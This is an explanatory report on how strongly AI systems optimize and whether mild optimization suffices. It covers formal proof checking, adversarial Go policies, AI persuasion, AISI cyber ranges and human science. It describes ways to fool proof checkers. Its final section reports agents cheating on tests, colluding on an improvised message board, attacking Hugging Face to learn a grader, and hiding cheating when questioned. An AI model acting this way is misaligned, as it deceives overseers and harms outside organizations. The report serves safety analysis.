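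Sometimes the original question has more than one meaning. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, tested a proof-search agent on open problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed its results on 353 formal statements drawn from Erdős's problems. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but only four of the problems were unambiguously settled. One of the other three asked about the "density" of certain sets of numbers, which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and the claim is still open for a third. In their own test, Adamczewski and Bloom reduced the risk of formalizing the wrong meaning by having Bloom compare every machine-translated statement with the original problem.

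#### When the paper and the Lean code differ

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows another way the gap can appear. In September 2026, the company announced that a model had proved that a smooth flow can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the mathematics breaks down. It published a paper and a Lean version of the proof.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds that the Lean code is not a faithful translation of the paper. The code often assumes tighter limits on how quickly certain functions change, so it proves less than the paper claims at those steps. One example is an estimate in the paper's Lemma 8.6. A successful Lean check therefore doesn't show that the written argument is right.

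Anders Hansen, a Cambridge mathematician who led a study of the mismatch, still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI has said that its models may have produced two different proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether such a singularity can form, but a mathematician who wants to learn the method from the paper and use it elsewhere would be relying on the version nobody has checked.

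### Attacks on the checker and side effects of the search

A system that can't prove a theorem might try to fool the program that checks its proof. Epoch's test uses Comparator, a checker that Lean's developers designed to withstand deliberate cheating. Without its precautions, a submission could redefine a term in the theorem to make the theorem trivial, add the conclusion as an axiom, or switch off the kernel's checks. Since Lean can run arbitrary code while compiling a file, a submission could even try to alter the verdict directly.

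Comparator compiles the submission in an isolated environment. It then requires the statement and every definition it depends on to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and has the kernel recheck the whole proof. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment, but not the prover.

Checkers of other kinds are easier to exploit. HorizonMath, another test of open problems, sometimes accepts a formula if its value agrees with a known number to many decimal places. A model could type in the number itself, so the test needs a second AI to reject such answers, and that AI can make mistakes. Checkers can also miss correct solutions. Epoch removed two problems from a different collection in July 2026 because their checking programs might have done this.

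A proof checker doesn't test how a system found the proof. The Next Web reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes proof. If one of them had broken into another computer to get more processing power, the proof would have been just as valid. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied it, and reading the Lean code wouldn't settle who is right.

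A general agent that can run any command could do a lot of damage while producing a correct proof. Epoch addressed this risk separately from proof checking. Its agents worked on computers with no network access and used a stored library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and only the text of the proof left the machine. A system like AlphaProof needs such confinement less, because its only moves are steps in a proof.

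### Which valuable problems have a checkable form?

People can pose a problem this way if they can define success entirely by things a computer can inspect. Many problems outside pure mathematics qualify. For example, an engineer can specify that a compiler must preserve the meaning of every program it translates, or that a chip's circuit must add any two numbers correctly, and ask for a proof. Searching for such designs could be valuable and fairly safe, as long as the specification includes everything important.

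Adamczewski and Bloom note that, within mathematics, the format works only if Lean's library already contains the definitions a conjecture needs or someone can add them briefly. Somebody also has to find the conjecture. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering what the crucial intermediate results should be is often much harder than proving them. A checker, like splitting a task into small steps, helps only after someone has chosen the right goals.

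A program can't check a cancer drug the way it can check a formal proof. It can confirm that a molecule has a certain structure and that a simulation predicts the molecule will bind to a certain protein, but people have to run experiments to find out whether the drug helps patients.

A proof checker can't check most alignment research either, which supports Yudkowsky's view that it has little in common with proving the ABC conjecture. A prover could show that an agent defined by certain equations will always let its operators switch it off. It is harder to show that a trained neural network behaves like that agent. Plans built on formal verification need a mathematical description of the AI and its surroundings that is accurate enough to settle this, and a proof checker can't supply one.

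## Whether tasks with an opponent demand more optimization than scientific ones

Most scientific problems don't change in response to the person working on them. A solvent's boiling point stays the same when a chemist starts to measure it. Someone trying to win a lawsuit, an election or a war faces opponents who study each move and respond to it. An AI that optimizes mildly enough to be safe in a laboratory might therefore be useless against a rival.

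### A bridge and a lock

Suppose a town needs a bridge that can carry 40 tonnes, and one in eight of a competent engineer's designs would do. Choosing one of those takes 3 bits of selection. If the load stays the same, the bridge will still be good enough in thirty years.

The town also needs a lock for its vault. Suppose a thief knows ten ways to open locks, and any design has an even chance of resisting each one, independently of the others. Only one design in 1,024 resists all ten, so choosing a good lock takes 10 bits of optimization. If the thief learns one new technique a year, the locksmith needs one more bit every year. After 20 years, the thief knows 30 techniques, and only about one design in a billion will resist them all.

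The thief also has the advantage of moving second. The locksmith can only choose a lock that stops the techniques she knows about, while the thief can examine the finished lock and look for new ones. Each new technique has an even chance of working, so he needs to try about two on average, whereas the locksmith has to search through a thousand designs to stop the old techniques.

### What contests reward

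Predicting the opponent is a large part of winning a contest, whereas an AI that designs bridges has no use for modeling anyone's mind. Hiding one's plans also helps, since an opponent who sees a plan coming can prepare for it. A bridge takes a fixed amount of steel, but a contestant can nearly always use more money, computers or allies because the other side may be getting more too.

An AI that learns to win contests in the open world also learns to get around people who want to stop it. This adds to Soares's worry about planners that treat their operators as obstacles.

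Yudkowsky ranked nanotechnology as a less dangerous subject than AI code or human psychology, though he considered even "engineering nanosystems" lethally dangerous. The ranking was part of his case against using AI to solve alignment, which he thought would require both of the more dangerous subjects. When he and Ngo discussed what made those subjects worse, Yudkowsky said that understanding some subjects puts dangerous strategies within easy reach.

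His ranking only partly matches the distinction between fixed problems and opponents. Writing AI code involves no opponent, yet he put it with psychology. He was ranking subjects by what else an AI could do once it understood them.

Paul Christiano wants AI to have many of the skills that Yudkowsky would leave out. He hopes for aligned systems that can run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as unaligned ones. People could then compete successfully against a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. One reply was that equal ability isn't enough if attackers have the advantage. Christiano expected societies to respond to new dangers as they usually do, with protective technology, laws and treaties.

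### Beating superhuman Go programs

An experiment in Go measured how much an attacker can gain by training after its opponent is fixed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any human. The adversary practiced against frozen copies of KataGo and could query KataGo's network about any position. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

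The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Searching more helps KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

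A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. The trick comes close to the short instructions Richard Korzekwa had imagined for beating a chess expert.

Defending KataGo was much harder than attacking it. An earlier adversary had won by tricking KataGo into passing too soon. The researchers added a rule against premature passing, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. But a new adversary trained against the repaired program discovered the ring attack.

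In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. The final defender rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still beat it in 81% of games, though it won less often when the defender searched more. Switching KataGo to a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

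These results count against the idea that beating a strong opponent always takes a stronger and more dangerous optimizer. The attackers were narrow programs that could only exploit one opponent's blind spot. But they trained against a fixed opponent, and an attacker whose opponent keeps learning has to keep developing new attacks. Wang and colleagues found that attacking KataGo took more compute once it had practiced on ring positions, and they thought much more practice might make the compute needed to exploit it impractical.

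### Contests over what people think and do

Go programs can become superhuman by playing against themselves, without any data about people. In 2022, Meta built a program called Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray one another. Meta AI (2022) explained that a player in such a game has to model what humans will actually do, and that a program that only imitated past human play was relatively weak. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Cicero inferred the other players' beliefs and intentions from their messages and wrote its own messages to support its plans.

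Meta AI reported that Cicero played 40 games against 82 people and sent an average of 130 messages per game. Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Meta credited some of Cicero's success to honesty with allies, so an AI can use a model of people without deceiving them, at least in some games. Each person played Cicero only about three times on average, which gave them little chance to find a weakness like KataGo's.

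By 2026, general-purpose models were outperforming experts at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments by researchers from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

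The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then studied how the AI would have handled their own conversations, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and length. Normally it sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. So the AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information, which doesn't require the detailed model of human psychology that worried Yudkowsky. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly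 missed the inaccurate ones. Selecting a system only for its ability to change minds therefore does little to make its claims true.

In the last experiment, the AI competed with professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7. When the researchers contacted people from the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

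The experiments show that AI is a strong persuader, but not how it would do against a rival who could answer each claim, because nobody argued the other side in these conversations.

### A hardened network that nobody was watching

AISI also tests whether AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten by May. The networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

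AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved it in every completed run (11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at 15.4 hours and $168.

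AISI had asked for these attacks and switched off the models' safeguards, so the results measure the models' ability to attack, not their willingness. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. Most importantly for the question of opponents, the network had automated protection but no security team. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't show a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

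For the models, Zero Energy was more like the bridge than a contest, because it did not respond to what they tried. For AISI, it was like the lock, because it kept out GPT-5.6 Sol but failed against the next generation without having changed. More search by the attacker also kept helping on AISI's earlier networks, where *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance improved steadily with each multiplication of computing power and showed no sign of leveling off.

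Defenders can use the same ability before an attacker does. When AISI had several recent models probe its own systems, every model found weaknesses worth fixing.

### Where the distinction breaks down

Living things can adapt to a treatment. A drug that kills most of a tumor leaves behind the cells that resist it, and those cells multiply. Treating cancer is therefore somewhat like facing an opponent, although the tumor can't plan, bluff or study the chemist. Doctors can exploit these limits by using several drugs at once. If one cell in a million resists each of two drugs, independently, only one in a trillion resists both, so a tumor of a billion cells would contain about 1,000 cells resistant to each drug and most likely none resistant to both.

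Scientists also have rivals, but a race between two mathematicians to publish first makes speed more valuable without making the theorem harder to prove. Competing for funding is more like facing an opponent, because one applicant's success can be another's failure. Hackenburg and colleagues count investment and institutional policy among the decisions that rival parties try to sway. A laboratory with a promising molecule still has to raise money and recruit patients, and it could lose to a worse project with a more persuasive AI. People can do the fundraising and recruiting themselves while an AI searches for the molecule, but this may put them at a disadvantage.

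On the other hand, a defender can sometimes win through the design of a system. If a locksmith adds one more ten-digit wheel to a combination lock, a thief who tries every combination will take ten times as long. Modern encryption makes the gap between the defender's work and the attacker's much larger. A computer that tested a trillion keys a second would need about ten quintillion years to try every 128-bit key. The owner can pick the key at random, which takes no optimization, because almost any key is as good as any other.

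Such a defense stops only the attacks its design covers. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use can't be broken by a shortcut, and mathematicians or AI systems may find one. An attacker can also trick an employee into revealing the key. Similarly, the rule against premature passing in Go completely stopped one kind of attack but did not protect against others.

### Can a mild system compete?

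Suppose two companies are bidding for a contract, and their AI systems draw proposals from the same base distribution. The cautious company submits the best of 8 proposals, and its rival submits the best of 1,024. Each of the 1,032 proposals is equally likely to be the best, so the cautious company wins 8 times in 1,032, or less than 1% of the time.

To get even odds, the cautious company must also draw 1,024 proposals, which raises the limit on its expected hidden harm from 8 times the base distribution's to 1,024 times. If the rival draws more, the cautious company has to do the same, so in a contest between equals, the more aggressive side sets the amount of optimization for both.

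In the persuasion study, the AI limited to human speed and length moved opinions 4.2 points less than the unrestricted one, so a campaign that adopted the limit alone would give up an advantage. If every campaign had to follow the limit, none would fall behind by doing so. Rules can therefore keep optimization mild, provided that someone can enforce them.

A mild system can also win if it starts from a better position. If one in eight of the cautious company's proposals would beat anything its rival could find, 3 bits of optimization are enough. Christiano's hope has a similar basis, since the people using aligned AI would outnumber the coalition they had to resist. An advantage in AI models may not last long. In 2025, models that anyone can download trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months on AISI's cyber tests, and by July 2026 AISI had found a narrower gap.

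Yudkowsky's pivotal act is meant to end the contest before rivals catch up. If rivals have no time to respond, the AI faces something closer to a fixed problem. But it may need to keep its plans secret until it acts, and to predict who would try to stop it.

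## What human science and engineering reveal

People have eradicated smallpox, built power grids that span continents and landed on the Moon. Millions took part, and none of them was a powerful enough optimizer to endanger everyone else. This seems to contradict the claim that hard tasks need a dangerous optimizer. Whether it does depends on how much of the search for solutions each person did and on what kept these efforts safe.

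### Discoveries made more than once

On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone a few hours before a competitor, Elisha Gray. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives other examples, including the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959, and the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented independently in the 1930s. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 such cases and argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, whoever makes it.

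In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist of science Robert Merton proposed "that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them.

Near-simultaneous discovery gives a rough measure of how far an idea was from what experts already knew. Suppose 100 laboratories work on a problem for a year and two of them solve it. Each had about a one in 50 chance, so success took less than 6 bits of selection relative to a competent laboratory's work. The rest of the optimization came from the theories and equipment they all started with.

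However, a list of coincidences can't show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure this. In a 1966 survey of academic scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said someone had beaten them to their current project. Clancy assumes they were halfway through on average, which puts the chance of being scooped at about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where a database records even unpublished results, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. For US patents, the figure was about 0.02%.

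Suppose someone drops an idea, and each year there is a 2% to 3% chance that somebody else publishes it. Clancy calculates that the idea then has a 54% to 67% chance of remaining unpublished for 20 years.

Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, which found that two or more independent teams invented almost every one at nearly the same time. This happens because people crowd around ideas they expect to matter. Among clusters of related proteins, for example, the most popular attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median. If someone else has a 10% chance each year of discovering an idea, the chance that nobody else finds it within 20 years is only 12%. Clancy concludes that science's major discoveries are robust to the loss of any one discoverer but its minor ones are not, and that the most fragile discoveries are those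 whose importance nobody sees in advance.

A discovery made only once may have been hard to reach, or nobody else may have been looking. Brian Potter, in an extract in (Roughly) Daily, discusses the maser, the forerunner of the laser. The physicist Charles Townes and two Soviet physicists, Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, worked it out independently at about the same time. This suggests that it may have taken less insight than one would guess from the decades its ingredients had already existed. Wartime radar had recently given physicists microwave equipment and the skill to use it, so the maser was probably much easier to invent by 1950 than in 1930.

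Distance also depends on where a scientist was trained. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years asking colleagues about a problem that had stumped him. When the Cold War ended, he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

### The same brains with more knowledge

Human brains have hardly changed since people lived by hunting and gathering. According to *William Fielding Ogburn*, Ogburn treated mental ability as nearly constant and thought that inventions mostly recombine or modify what a culture already has. If he was right, nearly all the progress from stone tools to spacecraft came from improvements in the base distribution, and individuals did not become stronger optimizers.

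The anthropologists Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich call a society that accumulates ideas in this way a "collective brain". They argue that its output depends on how many people it connects and how faithfully they copy one another, as well as on how clever they are. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested part of this idea by asking people to make a wheel roll down a track faster by moving weights along its spokes. Each person had five tries and passed the last two designs, with their speeds, to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve.

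Nobody in those chains searched hard, yet together they optimized the wheel. This supports the view that strong results can come from a process with no strong searcher in it. It is less reassuring about hidden harms, since people who don't know why a design works are unlikely to notice what else it does.

### More researchers for each advance

Even if most advances are short steps, research has become harder as knowledge has grown. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared growth in several industries with the research effort behind it. They found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

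Measured in bits, these figures suggest only a modest increase in the depth of search each advance needs. If all the additional chip researchers spent their time examining more candidates for each improvement, they would examine 18 times as many, which is about 4 more bits of selection. The true increase may be larger, because a modern researcher with a computer can screen far more candidates than earlier researchers could. If each one examined 1,000 times as many, the total increase would be about 14 bits. But much of the additional effort may go into more steps per advance, each requiring no deeper a search than before.

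Researchers have responded mainly by working together. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi found that the average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. A 2015 paper measuring the Higgs boson's mass listed more than 5,000. Jones argues that new scientists have more to learn before they reach the frontier, so they specialize and need colleagues who know the rest. Human research has thus become more decomposed as it has become harder. Unlike the models in the decomposition experiments, however, people can ask what a colleague's part is for.

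### How Apollo divided the search

The Apollo program shows that the selection in a large project can be spread across many people. In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely within the decade. At its peak, the program employed about 400,000 people. Yudkowsky remarked to Ngo that natural selection had not optimized humans to fly into space. No one at NASA, the US space agency, could have designed the whole system alone.

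One early decision was how to get to the Moon. A single huge rocket could fly there directly, several rockets could launch parts of a ship to be assembled in Earth orbit, or a small lander could separate from a mother ship in lunar orbit and rejoin it later. NASA chose the lander in 1962, after the engineer John Houbolt campaigned for it. Choosing one of three options takes about 1.6 bits. Identifying the lander as an option took more bits, but Yuri Kondratyuk, a self-taught engineer in the Russian Empire, had described the idea decades earlier.

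The rocket's main engine, the F-1, needed much more trial and error. Violent pressure waves could build up in the combustion chamber and destroy the engine within moments, and nobody could predict from theory which designs would be stable. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the waves died out, then changed the plate that injected the fuel and tried again. They ran about 2,000 full-scale tests. If every test had tried a different design and the engineers had kept the best, that would have been about 11 bits of selection.

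Other parts mostly existed already. Engineers calculated the trajectories from Newton's laws, and the navigation software used a method for combining uncertain measurements that Rudolf Kálmán had published in 1960.

Thousands of such choices add up to an enormous total, but tests, calculations and earlier knowledge kept each one manageable. Counting tests leaves out the many designs that the engineers rejected in their heads before building any. The 11 bits therefore measure only the selection among designs that good engineers thought worth testing.

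Dividing the work also had a drawback. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. The cabin had high-pressure pure oxygen, a lot of flammable material, and an inward-opening hatch that the crew couldn't open against the pressure. There was a reason for each feature, and similar oxygen atmospheres had worked in earlier spacecraft. The combination was deadly, as with the staffing cuts that are each safe alone. NASA found the flaw only through the accident, then replaced the hatch and much of the flammable material and changed the cabin atmosphere used on the ground.

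The program was also easy to stop. By the end of 1970, NASA had canceled three planned landings, largely because of its shrinking budget. Many people who worked on Apollo wanted it to continue and lobbied for it, but they didn't sabotage the decision. NASA had wanted to reach the Moon in Soares's behaviorist sense, since it got around every technical obstacle on the way, but it was still corrigible because its members had other loyalties and the public controlled its money.

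### Handaxes, nuclear power and von Neumann

Ngo argued that evolution hardly optimized human brains for science. If so, training an AI on science might produce much less of the cunning that evolution did select for. In his dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested asking how much additional reward an AI that designs nanotechnology would get from learning to model people, compared with getting better at nanotechnology.

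Yudkowsky answered that humans didn't get their abilities that way. Evolution selected for abilities like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the ability to build nuclear power plants came along with them. He suggested that outwitting other people required modeling them, and that early humans could then model themselves too, which made their intelligence more general. He acknowledged that an AI might conceivably design nanotechnology with specialized abilities, the way a beaver builds dams. But he noted that no animal has evolved to smelt iron to make itself claws, though iron claws would be useful.

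The same history supports both men. It shows that general ability can produce science as a by-product, so Yudkowsky is right that the two can share machinery, but it doesn't show that science can come only from general ability. Natural selection never favored animals for doing physics, so nobody knows what selection for physics alone would have produced. Yudkowsky conceded a version of this when he said that someone who didn't know about eyes and ears would assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

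They also disagreed about the most capable people. Ngo observed that humans differ greatly in their goals and styles of reasoning, depending partly on the culture that raised them, and that early AIs might likewise differ from a pure consequentialist. Yudkowsky thought such differences begin to fade near Einstein's level. His example was John von Neumann, who made major contributions to mathematics, physics and computing but, Yudkowsky said, also applied his intelligence outside science and formed opinions about politics. Von Neumann also helped develop the theory of utility functions, which describes how a consistent agent ranks outcomes.

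Von Neumann is a good example of abilities that carry over between fields, but he is one man. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, then turned down a million-dollar prize and withdrew from public life. Von Neumann reportedly drove recklessly and neglected his health, which seems inconsistent with carefully maximizing anything. All great scientists also share one evolutionary history, so even a perfect correlation among them would be weak evidence about minds that developers train in another way.

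Von Neumann was probably as strong an individual optimizer as humanity has produced. He worked on the design of the atomic bomb, later served on the US Atomic Energy Commission, and is said to have favored a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. But he could only advise, and the people who made the decision chose not to attack.

### What keeps groups of people safe

The argument from human achievement seems weakest on this point. Even the cleverest person has roughly the same abilities as other people, needs their help and can be arrested. Groups have often suffered terribly when they faced much more powerful ones, as the peoples of the Americas did under European colonization. An AI as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond a child might not need anyone's cooperation.

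Apollo engineers also relied on shared values to fill gaps in one another's instructions. They knew without being told that a faster trip was worthless if it killed the crew. An AI that pursues a stated goal might not fill such gaps.

This objection is strong against a single superhuman agent and weaker against many AIs of roughly human ability, which could check one another as people do. But people can do this because they differ enough that a plot or a mistake seldom has everyone's support. If copies of one model replaced all 400,000 Apollo workers, they would share blind spots, and if one copy had an unintended goal, the others probably would too.

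Humans searching collectively are a powerful optimizer, and many species have become extinct because they were in the way. Humanity also harms itself by accident. In the late 1920s, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues looked for a refrigerant that would neither poison people nor catch fire. With the help of the periodic table, they quickly found one among the chlorofluorocarbons. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The harm came from omitting a requirement that nobody knew to include, then producing the gases on an enormous scale. Midgley's search was short, so extreme optimization wasn't the cause.

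The atomic bomb is a different kind of case. Soon after two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in late 1938, groups in Paris and New York independently showed that fission releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs. The Manhattan Project then divided the work of building a bomb among more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat left for reasons of conscience in 1944, the others carried on without him, much as Shen and colleagues' teams of AI agents did when one agent refused.

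So ordinary people taking modest steps can produce something catastrophic, and splitting up the work made it easier to keep them from objecting. But the bomb worked as its makers intended, so it is evidence that hard tasks can be dangerous because of who chooses the goal. It provides little evidence about whether strong search tends to produce results its operators don't want. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 is a closer example of that problem. The device exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a nuclear reaction, and the fallout reached inhabited islands.

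### A century of research in a year

Much of what people want from AI is faster science. Suppose a field makes one advance a month, and each advance requires choosing the best of a good researcher's 100 ideas, which is 6.6 bits of selection. The field makes 1,200 advances in a century. An AI working 100 times as fast would make them in a year, still using only 6.6 bits at each step. The total is about 8,000 bits at either speed, and if each step carries its own small risk, the total risk is also the same.

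People would have less time to react, because the AI would make a new advance about every seven hours and they couldn't study each one before the next arrived. Some harms also appear at a pace that research can't speed up. More than 40 years passed between Midgley's discovery and the warning about ozone. At 100 times the normal speed, an AI could do more than 4,000 years' worth of research in that time, much of it perhaps building on the mistake. Faster research would also help people find harms. Molina and Rowland used chemistry and calculation to warn about ozone a decade before other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

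A deadline can also make a search deeper, because thinking faster doesn't make cells grow or patients recover faster. If a laboratory had time for 100 experiments in a century and the AI has time for only one, the AI has to predict which of the 100 will work. Picking the best by thought alone means the AI does 6.6 bits of selection that the laboratory would have done by experiment, and it needs a model of the world good enough to replace the other 99 experiments. The distinction between speed and depth therefore holds best in mathematics and software, where the AI can run tests as fast as it can think, and less well in medicine.

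Yudkowsky objects that humans cannot do the most important tasks at any speed they have managed so far. He told Ngo that being barely smarter than a human wouldn't be enough to carry out a pivotal act. If it were, he said, he would have been gathering the smartest people he could find to try one.

A record of failure is weak evidence of a problem's depth. If 10,000 serious and independent attempts have all failed, the chance of success per attempt is probably below one in 3,300. The problem would then need at least about 12 bits beyond expert practice, roughly the F-1 engine's figure, but the failures don't show whether it needs 13 bits or 300. Many problems have had far fewer than 10,000 serious attempts. Clancy's figures suggest that most ideas wait a long time because few people are looking for them. An AI could find those ideas by looking in more places, without thinking more deeply than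 people do.

Speed helps only if AI stays near human ability long enough for people to use it. Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 that less than five years would separate AI of roughly human ability from AI that could destroy the world if someone ran it on more hardware. At 100 times the human pace, AI could do 500 years of research in five years, if the people running it kept it at that level while their competitors built stronger systems.

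## How AI agents have behaved on hard tasks in practice

In 2023, Soares claimed that AI would get better at long projects only by pursuing targets more persistently. Nobody could test this at the time because no AI could finish a long project. By 2026, developers had agents (AI models that use tools and take many steps on their own) that could work on a task for days, and detailed records of what those agents did when they got stuck.

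METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports time horizons of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for its GPT-5 (2025). By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, though METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

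Cheating has since made the measure harder to use. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden solutions. The model's estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs with cheating, and METR does not consider any of these estimates reliable.

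### The July attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident of 2026 began when OpenAI ran a routine test of its models' hacking ability. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. Roughly 1,200 agents found a shared message board that one of them had improvised, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four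 private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most 6% of the agents used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. But of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% joined. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but METR describes only one that stayed out of it for that reason.

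Much of this effort was unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers their tasks required. They didn't submit them because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

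METR based this partly on the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack. Ninety-seven were interested in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasons, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and didn't have time to check the results carefully. OpenAI, by contrast, says the agents were trying to find the solutions.

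### How often agents overstep in other tests

AISI counts a model as cheating when it takes an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve its task's goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). All five models AISI compared cheated in some of their cyber tests, at rates between 7.8% and 14.1% according to The Decoder. The models often failed to admit it when AISI questioned them afterward.

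Agents also cheated on longer tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* says that METR documented 44 cases of agents overreaching, deceiving their operators or both, and that 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. The 44 cases don't give a rate, because METR collected them from company reports and its own tests without counting all the runs in which agents didn't misbehave.

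In late July 2026, AISI had seven models attack two simulated networks in 122 runs. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 out-of-scope actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs.

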